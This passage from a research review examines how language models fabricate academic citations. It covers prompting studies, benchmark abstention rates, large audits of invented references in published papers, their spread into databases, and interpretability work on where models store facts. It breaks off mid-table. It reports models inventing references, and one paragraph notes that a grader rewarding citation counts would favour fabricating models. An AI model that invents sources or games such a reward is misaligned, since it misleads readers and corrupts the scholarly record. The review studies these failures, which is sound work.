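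Part of the effect also arises because answers with more citations have more chances to be counted as fabricated. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fabricated, and the request raised the average number of citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48. In the larger set of fifteen checkpoints, Naboulsi measured how much more the request affected post-trained models than base models. The odds ratio was 6.75, where 1 would mean no difference, and adjusting for the number of citations reduced it to 2.28.

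Naboulsi also built a simple grader that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether their format looked right. It rated the final version of OLMo 2 above the base version in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it nearly always rated them equal. A training process that rewarded the number of citations would therefore favor the models that fabricate more, but the result does not show that the developers of these models used such a reward.

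Naboulsi trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity, to distinguish fabricated citations from real ones in Tülu 3 8B. Given one of each, the probe would rank them correctly about 89% of the time. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. Invented and recalled references thus seem to differ inside this model, although that doesn't mean the model can identify the fake ones.

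### Instructions, guessing and abstention

Users can make the problem worse by insisting on sources. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot under different citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without any requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. Dropping the requirements therefore seems to replace one kind of error with another. The study averaged nine documents per system, so the direction of the effect is more credible than any estimate of its size would be.

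An instruction can also make models cite less often. When Naboulsi told models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%. Some of the lost citations may have been real.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions, to measure how readily models abstain. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as how often it guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

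This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly, gives wrong answers to 15% and declines to answer the other 15% has a hallucination rate of 50%. A low rate doesn't imply that a model knows much. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

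The firm's main index combines knowledge and restraint on a scale from −100 to 100, where a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and that the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 has scored 43. Artificial Analysis also reports that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model would have answered about 24% wrongly and declined about 9%. It would then have answered wrongly, rather than declining, on nearly three quarters of the questions it did not get right.

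The test includes no requests for references, and the evidence on references from recent models conflicts. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports that 35.3% of responses from the five tested models first released in 2026 were fabricated and 31.8% were correct in every field. Two of the 26 models declined a substantial share of the prompts. By contrast, Gubailovsky reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") that Stanford researchers found almost no invented references from the newest models. The two groups may have tested different models or asked for different kinds of references. The biomedical results also varied about tenfold from model to model, so an average for 2026 models is a poor guide to any one of them.

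### Search and self-checking

Models with web search still invent sources. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems. They counted a link as hallucinated if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. This is an imperfect way to separate invented addresses from pages that once existed, because the archive is incomplete.

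Across ten systems, the share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report. The two research agents, from Google and OpenAI, had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, so Google's accounts for the difference. In four other OpenAI models, every dead link lacked an archived copy. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that these models did not copy the addresses from search results, although they could not inspect the systems.

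Because all of these systems could search, the study can't show how much search helped. For a rough comparison, Rao and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that only 40% to 70% of medical links were valid when models had no search. Search seems to help a lot, but the two studies used different questions and checks. Naboulsi cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even with retrieval.

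Checking the links afterwards helped a great deal. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a link loads and, if it doesn't, looks for an archived copy. The models could use it to correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links, whether invented or merely outdated, fell in all three:

| Model | Before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
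| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the final rates of dead links are probably a little higher than the table suggests. The method also works only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Even a working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

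### Samples, databases and prompts

Several of these results come from small samples. If Niimi's 100 references were a random sample of what GPT-4.1 produces for such requests, the true share of invented works could be between about 11% and 26%. Those references also come from only one model and one field. Chen and colleagues examined 108,000 references, though mainly to study what happens inside a model.

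Larger studies have to automate the checking, and bibliographic databases have gaps. Of the 75 references that Naser's procedure had classed as clear failures, a web search found 8 to be real. Naboulsi's database check agreed with hand-assigned labels on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations. Adding a language model that searched the web raised agreement to 96%, but in a later sample with more fabrications, this judge caught only 78% of them. It also became stricter partway through the work, for reasons Naboulsi could not determine. The size of the effects depends on how citations are checked. Under the procedure Naboulsi originally registered, the rate for post-trained models asked for citations is 57%, not 74%.

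Database gaps matter most for obscure works. A paper that few websites mention is harder for a model to recall and more likely to be missing from a database. If researchers count every missing record as a fabrication, they will find more fabrication in obscure fields even if models do equally well there. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) addresses this with a separate "unresolved" category for references that nobody can reliably confirm or rule out.

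The prompts also differ from ordinary use. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident exist but also to list at least eight, so a model confident of only five could not follow both instructions. The biomedical study requested complete bibliographic details and notes that rates in natural use may differ. Niimi and Naser tested models without search, so their results measure parametric memory under pressure to answer and probably overstate how often current chatbots invent references when people ask open questions.

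## Audits of the scientific literature: fabricated references in published papers

Researchers audit the reference lists of real papers to find out how many references invented by language models end up in print. Prompting experiments can't show this, because they measure only how often models invent references on request. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

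### Counting the excess

The papers came from the online collections arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology), SSRN (social science and law) and PubMed Central (biomedicine). The first three mainly hold preprints and working papers, which authors post without waiting for peer review, while PubMed Central holds published articles. Zhao and colleagues extracted the titles from each paper's reference list and searched for them in the scholarly databases Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

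A cited title that matches no database entry may still belong to a real work. The work may be an old book that the databases don't cover, or the extraction software may have garbled the title. Human authors also made untraceable references before chatbots existed. *GhostCite* (2026), an audit of computer science conferences, found one in a USENIX Security paper from 2022. The 2022 paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", lists no authors for it, and attributes it to a 2021 conference whose proceedings don't contain it.

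Zhao and colleagues measured how common unmatched titles were before language models came into wide use, and attributed only the later increase to the models. Suppose that 5.0% of titles had no match before 2023 and 5.4% had none in 2025. Among 10 million references from 2025, 540,000 would be unmatched, and the method would count 40,000 of them as hallucinated without identifying which ones.

This works only if other causes of unmatched titles stayed about as common as before. More citations of web pages or software, for instance, could also raise the rate. But the increase does seem to be linked to AI use. Estimated rates were higher in arXiv subfields where more authors appeared to write with AI (a moderate correlation, r = 0.44), and in individual papers whose wording resembled AI-generated text. The method also misses some fabricated citations because it compares only titles. A real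 title with invented co-authors, a common error in the prompting experiments, counts as a match.

The rise in hallucinated references began in mid-2024 and had not leveled off by late 2025. In 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN were hallucinated. Most of the increase came from papers with a small share of untraceable references rather than from a few papers full of them. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates than large teams.

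Existing checks caught few of these nonexistent references. Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had higher rates of them than accepted submissions, but 78.8% of the nonexistent references still passed moderation. When preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their nonexistent references remained. Among biomedical journals, rates were lowest in the most influential tenth and highest in the least influential tenth, with no clear trend in between.

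### Checking references one at a time

Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 2026, and published the results as a letter to *The Lancet* in 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. For each reference with a PubMed number or a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), the researchers retrieved the record under that identifier and compared it with the citation. Where the two disagreed, they filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited title. They counted the reference as fabricated if none of the databases had the title, and as an ordinary reference error if the title existed but belonged to a different identifier.

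An audit that checked 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among its 30 references, all tailored to its narrow topic and credited to real urologists. When the audit ended, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers.

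In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) examined accepted papers from three machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and one computer security conference (USENIX Security). Their program, RefChecker, looks for each reference in several databases and searches the web for those it can't find. They counted a reference as likely hallucinated if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, but ignored differences in year or venue and small variations in names. In 2025, about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some award-winning papers also had them.

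### Why the rates differ

The audits differ in what they count and in whether they report a share of references or a share of papers.

| Audit | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Titles without a match, minus the rate before language models | 0.21% to 1.91% of references in 2025, depending on the collection |
| Topaz and colleagues | Titles in no database whose identifier leads to a different work | One paper in 277 in early 2026 |
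| Russinovich and colleagues | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | At least two in about one paper in 20 at two conferences in 2025 |

Many papers can contain a hallucinated reference even when only a small share of all references are hallucinated. If 0.27% of references were hallucinated and the hallucinated ones were spread randomly across papers, about 13% of papers with 50 references would contain at least one.

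The two biomedical audits differ by a factor of about 26 when both results are expressed per 10,000 papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are hallucinated. The papers that Topaz and colleagues audited had about 50 references each, so that rate would come to about 1,350 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025.

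One likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out the references they could not check through an identifier, about 23% of the total. If a little over 1% of those were invented, that alone would close the gap. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's report identified a 2025 materials science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently invented references whose DOIs lead nowhere. Topaz and colleagues also estimated the precision of their system but not its recall, according to Practical Neurology. About 91% of the references it labeled fabricated really were, but the share of all fabricated references that it caught is unknown. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high, since it includes anything else that made titles harder to match after 2023. The true rate of nonexistent titles in biomedicine probably lies between the two estimates.

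Audits of NeurIPS 2025 papers also report different rates of hallucinated citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes a scan of 4,841 of the papers by GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software. GPTZero's experts confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers, or about 1% of those scanned. Russinovich and colleagues found two or more in about 5% of papers. They counted wrong author lists even when the title was real, and their program, RefChecker, may have flagged some sound references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested RefChecker on 104 references that had been verified by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 problematic references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The sample came from only three documents, and Russinovich and colleagues used a strict definition of a hallucinated citation, so the error rate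 in their study may be much lower.

Manual checking can drastically reduce the number of references counted as fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. It used a conservative standard, so some of the other 434 may also be fabricated.

The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research could not be traced. The second version read the references from the surveys' source files instead of from PDFs and found that 13 of 9,012, or 0.14%, were fabricated. The original program had often treated the text after a DOI as part of the DOI, which made genuine references look invented. None of the 939 citations it had flagged as untraceable was fabricated. It had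 also extracted nothing from 16 papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

Two of the 13 included the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted. A program that only checks whether an identifier leads to a paper would have accepted both.

### From print into databases

Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar for their unmatched references. The share with entries based only on other papers' reference lists has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some of these entries refer to real works, such as blog posts by Tay that are listed this way because scholarly papers cite them.

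These entries can spread to other systems. Tay describes library software that turns a reference into a normal-looking catalog record, which readers can use to request a copy. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries from references alone, but they may match an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, giving that paper a false citation. Some authors also copy ready-made reference data into their papers without checking it. In a survey of 97 researchers for *GhostCite*, which Tay summarizes, 41.5% did this.

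Invented works can also have genuine DOIs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, searched Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, for two journals that do not exist and found 1,655 records presented as articles from them. Most were given publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the DOI registry's timestamps show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Any index that collects DOI data could import these records. The records are not evidence that anyone has cited the articles.

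Invented works that several papers have cited make later audits harder, because an audit that counts a title as real if Google Scholar lists it may accept them. Zhao and colleagues warn that detection methods may become less effective as such entries accumulate.

### From databases into later models

The feedback-loop hypothesis adds one more step, in which models train on papers with invented references and then repeat those references. Zhao and colleagues expect this because developers often train models on the open-access collections that the audit covered. Researchers have observed the earlier steps, in which invented references reach print and then databases. In Tay's test, ChatGPT with web search also accepted an invented reference. The training step remains an inference, because no study appears to have followed a particular invented reference from publication, through a training corpus,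 into a later model's answers.

Models may not memorize many invented references. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 began to recall computer science papers at around 90 citations, whereas the invented Williamson and Piattoeva article had 43, and most invented references probably have far fewer. But citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a model sees a reference in training, and training experiments are needed to determine how many documents it takes to teach a model something false. Even if a model memorized none of the invented references, thousands of them crediting the same prominent researchers could strengthen its tendency to put those names on references it invents.

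*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, by Topaz and several colleagues from the Lancet audit, comes closest to testing whether models have learned published fabrications. They took 50 published passages that had cited a fabricated reference, removed the reference and asked each model to supply the missing one. If the models had learned the published fabrications, these passages should have been good prompts for them. But when the models fabricated a reference, it generally differed from the published one. The titles they gave had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published titles, on a scale where 1 means identical, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases.

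That result favors fresh composition, but it doesn't rule out the feedback loop. The models date from March 2023 to May 2026, so developers must have trained some of them before the fabrications were in print. A better test would compare models trained before and after a fabricated reference appeared, with search turned off. Researchers would also need access to the later models' training text to confirm that it contained the reference.

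### Which model, and stored or composed

Audits rarely establish who or what produced a particular fabricated reference. Topaz and colleagues list careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts) as possible causes. They found 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total. This pattern fits a paper mill, though a paper mill may also use a language model. Even so, the timing of the overall increase in fabricated references and its link with AI-like wording are good evidence that models caused much of it.

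Invented author names sometimes hint at which model produced a reference. Brzozowski and Chung asked different models to make up experts and found that each model family tended to repeat certain names. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers, and one version of Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two thirds. Elena Vasquez was also the most frequent author in the Zenodo records, which were found by searching for journals rather than names. This points toward Claude, but real people also have that name, and one paper on ResearchGate lists both Vasquez and Thorne as authors. Names don't help identify the model when the references credit real researchers, as in the urinary surgery paper.

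An audit also cannot show whether a model had stored a reference or composed it when prompted. That would require at least asking the same model the same question many times, and a reference list records neither the model nor the prompt. Repetition across papers is ambiguous too. The analysis of the Williamson and Piattoeva reference that Digital Humanities Now summarized drew on 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. Authors may have copied these from one another, or models may have composed the same combination more than once. The many variants are easier to explain as separate inventions, although some could be altered copies.

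## Interpretability studies: where a model holds a fact

Interpretability researchers can look for a stored fact inside a model. Because they need the weights, most study models that anyone can download, which are usually smaller and older than those behind popular chatbots. Most of this research is about true facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Only a few studies look at fabricated citations, and they are recent.

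### MLP layers as key-value memories

MLPs contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP works like a lookup table that accepts partial matches. Apart from some constants, it computes

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ) vₘ

Here x is the list of numbers at one token position. Each key kᵢ is a list of weights, and the product x·kᵢ measures how well the text so far matches a pattern. The function f sets negative products to zero. Each value vᵢ makes certain next tokens more likely, and the layer adds the values, each weighted by the result for its key. A key and its value make up one neuron. In one illustration, a key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely to come next.

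To find out what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and retrieved the 25 training passages that best matched each key. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in every key's passages. The patterns mostly concerned wording in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and more often concerned meaning in the upper layers, such as passages about television shows.

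The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token was the actual next word of the best-matching passage only about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from every individual neuron's. The word "memory" is therefore misleading if it suggests one entry per fact. The layer adds up many partial matches, whether or not any training text supports the combination.

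### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which internal states matter for a particular fact. The method runs the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its internal state at every token position and layer.
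2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and leave the other words alone. "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, at one position and one layer. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

The effect of that state is the probability it brings back:

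indirect effect = P("Seattle" | corrupted, one state restored) − P("Seattle" | corrupted)

Repeating the third step for every position and layer maps the states that matter. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a similar prompt in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. The probability of "Seattle" was 92.3% in the clean run and 0.1% in the corrupted run, so a state that raised it from 0.1% to 50% would have an effect of about 50 percentage points.

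Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state to its original value, at layer 15 and the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. States just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected so close to the output. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

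In a further test of the MLPs' role, the researchers fixed the MLP outputs at the restored position at their corrupted values, so that restoring a state could not change them. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had almost no effect, which suggests that those layers influence the answer through the MLPs above them.

Meng and colleagues concluded from this that middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject and add properties the model has learned about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, and based a factual-editing method, ROME, on this idea.

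Causal tracing locates states that exist only while the model processes a prompt, but a fact is stored in the weights. A state at layer 15 may carry information that many earlier weights supplied, so locating the state doesn't establish which weights store the fact.

### Recall in stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and used only those the model completed correctly (here with "Apple").

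Recall begins with enrichment, in which the early MLP layers add a range of information about the subject to the model's internal state at the last token of the subject's name. This happens before the model has processed the part of the prompt that specifies which fact to recall. When researchers converted the state at that position into tokens, "Iron Man" yielded "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the higher layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words that Wikipedia associates with the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same way cut it by less than 30%.

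The model next passes the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. Attention in the upper layers then uses the relation to extract the matching property from the enriched subject. The researchers found this order by blocking attention from the last position to certain words at certain layers. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers, so the relation arrives before the subject's properties.

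Extraction involves selecting the answer from many candidates. At the subject's position, the right answer ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average. Attention moved it to first place at some layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2, while MLPs did so for 31.3%. In 30% of the extractions by attention in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of some attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention, linked the subject directly to the answer. Attention therefore seems to store some facts, which the account by Meng and colleagues did not include.

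Converting states into tokens is approximate, especially in early layers. The staged account also applies only to prompts that name a subject, such as "Who wrote this paper?" It does not apply to a request for papers on RFM analysis, because the model has to produce a title before there is any paper whose authors it could extract.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

If causal tracing found the layer that stores a fact, an edit at that layer should work best. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They ran causal tracing on each fact, used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers in turn, and measured how much closer each edit brought the false answer's probability to 100%.

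Tracing often pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, but edits within that range still worked. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits tended to be slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger (a correlation of −0.13).

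Part of this result could be a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when the edit imitated tracing by adding noise to the subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

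Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer could then override what several others contribute. They still credit tracing with identifying the subject's last token as important, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information during a computation, which is a separate question from where an intervention works best.

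*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates the components that look up a fact from those that later extract the answer, and reports that causal tracing selects more of the extraction components. Editing those may change the output while leaving the lookup intact. The paper argues that edits to the lookup components are more robust. If so, locating a fact does help researchers edit it, provided that they target the lookup stage.

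Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, question whether a successful edit shows where a model encodes something. They tested Alpaca-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method had picked out 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as encoding truthfulness. Adjusting those heads made answers more truthful, while the same simple adjustment to random heads usually had no noticeable effect.

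Wang and Veitch cast doubt on this apparently strong evidence of location by using training to search for the best possible adjustment. Adjusting 16 random heads this way often worked as well as adjusting the chosen ones, and nearly as well as an adjustment not restricted to particular heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked equally well. Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so single facts may behave differently, but the editing results from Hase and colleagues raise a similar doubt.

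These experiments suggest that changing a model at particular places can change its output about a fact, but that the fact may also be stored elsewhere. Such a change may be enough for a developer who only wants a different answer. Removing the old answer is harder, because other layers and attention heads may still hold parts of it.

### Wording, architecture and redundancy

Work from 2026 further weakens the idea that each fact has a single address. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three differently worded prompts:

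| Prompt | Layer that tracing found |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, rewording moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These examples show that one trace can be a poor guide for a method that edits a single layer, but they are isolated cases from a paper about a software tool, so we can't tell from them how common such shifts are. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) takes a similar position in its title.

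Other studies examine diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always adding the next one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared causal tracing with two other ways of locating factual recall in two of these models, LLaDA and Dream. The methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.98, so the location did not depend on the use of causal tracing. It predicted the best layers to edit much better in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) than in Dream (0.33), where edits also worked well in many layers that mattered less for recall. The mismatch that Hase and colleagues found is therefore not universal, but a developer could not know in advance whether a new model would have it.

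Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured redundancy in LLaDA on a scale where 1 means that restoring a component brings the answer back completely. No single MLP layer scored above about 0.03. The attention in the first layer scored 0.24, the next eight MLP layers together scored 0.78, and restoring both scored 0.94. Testing the MLP layers only one at a time would therefore have missed most of their combined effect.

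The order of recall also differed. In an ordinary language model, each position can use only earlier words, so in "Beats Music is owned by" the model adds information about the subject, "Beats Music", before it reaches the relation, "is owned by". In a diffusion model, positions can use words on both sides. LLaDA's first attention layer brought the wording of the relation into the subject's position, and the MLPs looked up the subject and relation together. The staged account thus depends partly on the type of model.

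*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looks for neurons tied to an entity, such as a person, rather than to one fact about it. It tests whether the same neurons give access to many facts about the entity, and whether they also work for its aliases, misspellings and names in other languages. If so, an entity might have a more stable location in the model than any single fact about it.

### Signals for known and unknown names

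Models also carry a signal for whether they recognize a name at all. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found it with sparse autoencoders, tools that break an internal state down into a few directions from a large learned set, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an MLP's own neurons are almost as easy to interpret.)

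"Do I Know This Entity?" tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, one direction in the model's internal activations was active almost only for known entities, and another almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men" activated the first, while the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men" activated the second.

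Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these directions affect what a model says by changing their strength in the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2. When they strengthened the "unknown" direction, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous player. When they removed that direction from the weights, the model refused far less often. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

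The mechanism is linked to staged recall, because the "unknown" direction reduced extraction heads' attention to the entity. Ferrando and colleagues had found the directions in the base model, which suggests that the model learned to abstain during post-training by using a signal it already had. However, the interventions were large, about twice the size of the normal internal state, and the effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

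In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and connected it to a false citation. When a user asks a question, features that lead to an "I can't answer" reply are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked the model to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write.

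Features for known names and known answers were active, although more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they prevented a refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It had also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher. The features apparently tracked how familiar the name was rather than whether the model knew a paper by that person.

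Karpathy and the paper are both real, but he did not write it. The researchers considered the answer a reasonable guess, since Karpathy and the paper both belong to deep learning. If the model was guessing, its weights need not contain a learned falsehood about who wrote the paper. As with the RFM reference, an edit that blocked this answer would not stop the model from giving another false one. A better signal for when the model can name a paper would address the cause.

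This is one example in one model, and the researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal range to get clear effects. They concluded that the features they found explain only part of the behavior.

### Tracing errors to parts of a reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models generate about 108,000 references from memory on 50 computer science topics. Each request was for 5, 10 or 15 references, and the study covered eight citation styles. They checked each field against the OpenAlex database and had a model with web search review the doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with the result for 93% of a sample of 200.

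Every model was least accurate on author names. When asked for 15 references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3% to 13% of references, compared with 11% to 40% for titles and 22% to 41% for years. An author list usually contains several names, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Citation style made no significant difference. The first two references in an answer were more accurate than the rest, perhaps because the models listed the papers they could recall best before filling the remaining places.

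Instruction training also made little difference. Qwen3-30B got 2.3% of references completely right before the training and 3.1% after, again with 15 references per request. This fits Naboulsi's results, in which post-training greatly increased how often models gave citations. Such training seems to change how often a model cites more than it changes the model's memory of the literature.

Chen and colleagues then looked for signs of error inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fed finished references back into the model, recorded its internal state at each token, and trained a separate linear probe for each field to tell right entries from wrong ones. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a wrong entry as more suspicious than a right one, for which guessing would give 0.5. Each probe scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on, but between 0.46 and 0.59 on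 the others.

A probe for wrong authors is therefore almost useless for detecting wrong titles, which is evidence against a single internal signal for "this reference is invented". The separation was weaker in Mistral-Small-24B, where probes carried over to other fields noticeably better, so it may be partly specific to one model. The probes also read the model's internal state at the tokens of a completed answer, so they can't show that this state encoded an error before the model wrote it, and they may rely on clues in the text itself. The year probe, for example, worked best at layer 2, where the model has done little processing.

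To find individual neurons, the researchers measured how much each one contributed to its layer's output:

contribution = |a| × ‖v‖ / ‖y‖

In the key-value account, a is the neuron's match score, v is its value and y is the output of the whole MLP layer. The double bars denote a vector's magnitude. A statistical procedure searched about 1.77 million neurons for those whose contribution reliably predicted errors in a given citation field, and kept between 30 (for DOIs) and 224 (for titles).

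The researchers then had the model generate new references while they set the selected neurons to zero or multiplied their activity by four. As a control, they set equal numbers of random neurons to zero. The table gives the percentage of references in which the targeted field was correct:

| Field | Unchanged model | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero | Selected neurons times four |
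|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
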